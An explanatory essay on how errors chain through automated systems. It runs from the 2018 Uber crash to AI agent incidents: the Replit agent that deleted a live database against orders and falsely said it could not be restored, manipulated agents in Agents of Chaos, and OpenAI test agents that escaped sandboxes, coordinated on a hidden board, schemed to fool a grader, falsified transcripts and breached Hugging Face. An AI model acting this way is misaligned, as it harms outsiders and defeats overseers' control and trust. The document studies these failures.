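On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with a driving system that was still in development, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent government agency, investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The error passed through four stages:

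1. **Classification.** The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. As Smart Cities Dive reported, it then changed its classification of her several times and could not predict her path. Its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.
2. **Braking.** The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. According to Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car*, it was also not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.
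3. **The second system.** The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but KQED reported that it was disabled.
4. **The operator.** Tempe police found that she had been watching a television show, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

The system therefore had evidence of an obstacle for 4.4 seconds before it recognised the danger. Many of the agents in the previous section also had evidence of their mistakes but did not act on it.

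The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. With the Volvo's braking disabled, the operator was the only safeguard against an error in Uber's software. She had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes before the crash. The studies of human reviewers suggest that people struggle to stay alert while watching a machine that usually works.

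### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but when Lemkin tried the restore function, it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

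No attacker was involved. The only barrier between the agent and the live data was an instruction in its context, which a model can fail to follow. Keeping the development and live databases separate would have prevented the damage despite the agent's mistake. The agent's second error was to report falsely that the data could not be restored, which could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. The public account comes mainly from Lemkin and Replit, so the cause of the deletion is less certain than the deletion itself.

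### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* describes a test of six agents on OpenClaw, the framework from the worm experiments. Each agent had its own virtual computer and email account, and the researchers' colleagues interacted with the agents in both friendly and hostile ways. The paper reports eleven cases in which something went wrong and several failed attacks.

A researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After asking for confirmation twice, it reset its email program, which cut off its own access to the account, and announced that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The next day Ash posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing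 a password, although the researcher who owned the secret had requested the deletion.

#### The nine-day exchange

The best-known case began when the owner of two agents, Ash and Flux, mistook their exchange for an endless loop. A user had been prompting them every few messages, but the owner saw them keep replying to each other, panicked and shut Flux down.

The researchers then tried to create a real one, in four attempts:

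1. They asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. It checked for about three minutes and stopped.
2. They asked it to keep updating a file and to check that the file stayed current. Ash started two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the setup was complete.
3. They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux, but resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
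4. They told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The paper reports the observed duration and token count, and infers that an outsider could use such a loop to waste an owner's computing resources. This is plausible, but 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 7,000 a day, which is not much for an agent. The two agents were also doing what they had been told, since nobody had told them when to stop. The second attempt is better evidence of an agent error, because Ash turned a simple request into two permanent programs without asking whether anyone wanted them.

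It is also unclear how independently the agents acted. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, and people were at least partly involved in most of the actions that looked autonomous.

#### Errors that passed between agents

In another case, a researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to follow special rules. Ash followed these rules when someone reminded it to check the date. It sent Flux a manipulative email meant to make Flux shut down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It also shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

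This case shows that altered rules can persist in one agent and that the agent can offer them to others. It does not include a second agent obeying them, so it shows only part of the chain that the laboratory worms completed.

In a third case, a safeguard failed because the information it relied on didn't carry over to a new channel. A researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the user ID was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of having refused the researcher and accepted the false identity. The researcher then had it delete its memory files and hand over administrator access.

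Another researcher used the same trick to make Ash warn its contacts about a dangerous person who did not exist. Ash emailed its whole mailing list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message. It also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher tried to make an agent broadcast instructions that would spread from agent to agent, but the agent refused every version, including those hidden in code and in an image. Separately, one agent warned another about a researcher's manipulation and the two agreed on a safety policy, which shows that communication between agents can spread warnings as well as errors.

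### Tests that reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

The chain began with a fault in how people had set up the tests, and the models' actions spread its effects beyond the tests. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Public libraries can easily amplify a fault in this way because one uploaded package can reach everyone who installs it.

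Such a fault can be hard to notice from the model's behaviour. A successful attack is the expected result in a test of hacking skill, so someone has to check separately that the target belongs to the test.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

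An OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, reconstruct the attack. The METR report is by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

#### Two months of warnings

According to OpenAI, the behaviour first appeared in training in May. One agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking for the file in a shared store of software packages called Artifactory, which many agents used. Other agents found such notes and left their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet, helped in part by information from the board. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had internet access they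 were not allowed to have.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy use of the store made it unavailable. The investigation on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weakness the agents had used and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

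At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the board existed or why it mattered, even though responders had identified it on 27 June. The warning reached people who could have acted on it, but its meaning was lost on the way, as can happen when one agent summarises another's work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments.

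On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages in the fresh store. OpenAI notes that the main model was in training while the first board existed. If the model learned to look for other agents then, erasing the board could not have removed that behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

#### How the conduct spread

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and often found the shared store and then one another. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted the first message, a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI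 had launched.

The board worked like a full mesh, but it also kept messages after their authors had stopped running. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent then divided work among hundreds of others, which often passed assignments on to more agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating with the new agent.

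The agents did much of this work because they wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They had inferred this from the paper that describes ExploitGym, but OpenAI's version had no such grader. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving their tasks, and they could have submitted those answers for full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected.

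The agents did correct some errors. One predicted from very little evidence when their computers would next restart, and others rejected its theory when the prediction failed. The belief about the grader was harder to test, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run and grading began only afterward. Some agents left programs behind to report on the grading, but the early programs usually revealed only that something had read the answer. As in the studies of checking, the agents were better at correcting errors when they could see the result.

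On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. A second agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join. About 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined.

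METR had a language model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

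METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but they suggest that most of the agents joined because they saw the attack as useful for their own goal, not because another agent had ordered them to. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers and may not have considered this cheating. METR found that the search for answers was usually a secondary motive, and that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

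A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. But METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Having hundreds of agents therefore provided no more warning than having one. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on the same internal model, so they were likely to share its tendencies, and they could also see that others were taking part.

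#### Where it stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, agents had run programs on 41 of the servers' worker processes and downloaded four private collections of code.

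Hugging Face, the victim, had ended the attack with its own safeguards six days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that they had already been cancelled.

#### What the investigators could not establish

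OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Almost all of the records came from 7 July or later. METR could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned changes would help. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

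METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own records, so that a transcript would show one command when the agent had run another. METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. All of the examples were small tests, but more skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so the transcripts could contain other false entries.

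METR's three investigators also could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no analysis agent lie, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

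The totals and the timeline are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. Some details are also unsettled. For instance, METR reports that the agent found two working sets of login details, while OpenAI reports 14 exposed sets.

### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a chain of errors is possible. *Agents of Chaos* uses this argument to justify its method, which aims to show that certain weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. After the Hugging Face attack, developers can no longer assume that agents in separate sandboxes will stay separate if they share a service.

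Case reports leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Fox Business reported that Uber's automated cars had crashed 37 times in 18 months, with one death. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance the cars drove. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona's authorities told investigators that they had collected no information from companies to monitor the safety of their operations.

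The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are not 700 independent examples, because they read the same board and mostly ran on the same model. The 90% rate of joining indicates how readily the conduct spread once the agents were on the board and a way in was known. For estimating how often a group of agents will create such a board, however, the whole attack is closer to a single observation.

Investigators also cannot fully test the explanation in a case report, because they can't repeat the event with one thing changed. They can argue that the Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, or that stopping the ExploitGym run on 27 June might have protected Hugging Face. Researchers can make such comparisons in planted-error experiments, but in simpler settings.

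#### Which incidents become public

Incidents that harm outsiders are harder to keep private, so the publicly known incidents are not a random sample. The NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents about the fatal crash in Tempe, far more than the public is likely to see about a minor collision. OpenAI publicly described the escapes of May and June after the attack on Hugging Face had led to an investigation. Other companies may have had similar escapes that harmed nobody and were never made public.

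The number of reported incidents also depends on how willing companies are to look for them and publish them. Suppose two companies each have ten sandbox escapes in a year. One monitors its tests closely, finds eight and publishes five, while the other finds two and publishes none. The public record would contain five incidents from the more careful company and none from the other. A rise in reported incidents can come from better monitoring, more use of agents or less reliable agents, and we can't tell which from the number of reports alone.

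The selection of incidents can make agents look worse as well as better. *Agents of Chaos* includes some failed attacks, but the researchers did not record all of them. Several people failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and a reader who sees only the success would overestimate how easy the agents were to manipulate.

Who controls an investigation also affects what gets recorded. The NTSB can investigate a crash without the company's invitation, but METR depended on OpenAI for access, much as the public depended on OpenAI for its account of the GPT-4o update. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and it stands by its conclusions. But it acknowledges that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its decisions in drafting and editing the report.

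METR has called for independent investigations that also look for root causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Such investigations would better explain single incidents. Estimating how often incidents occur would also require companies to report how many tests they ran, how closely they monitored them and how many harmless escapes they found.
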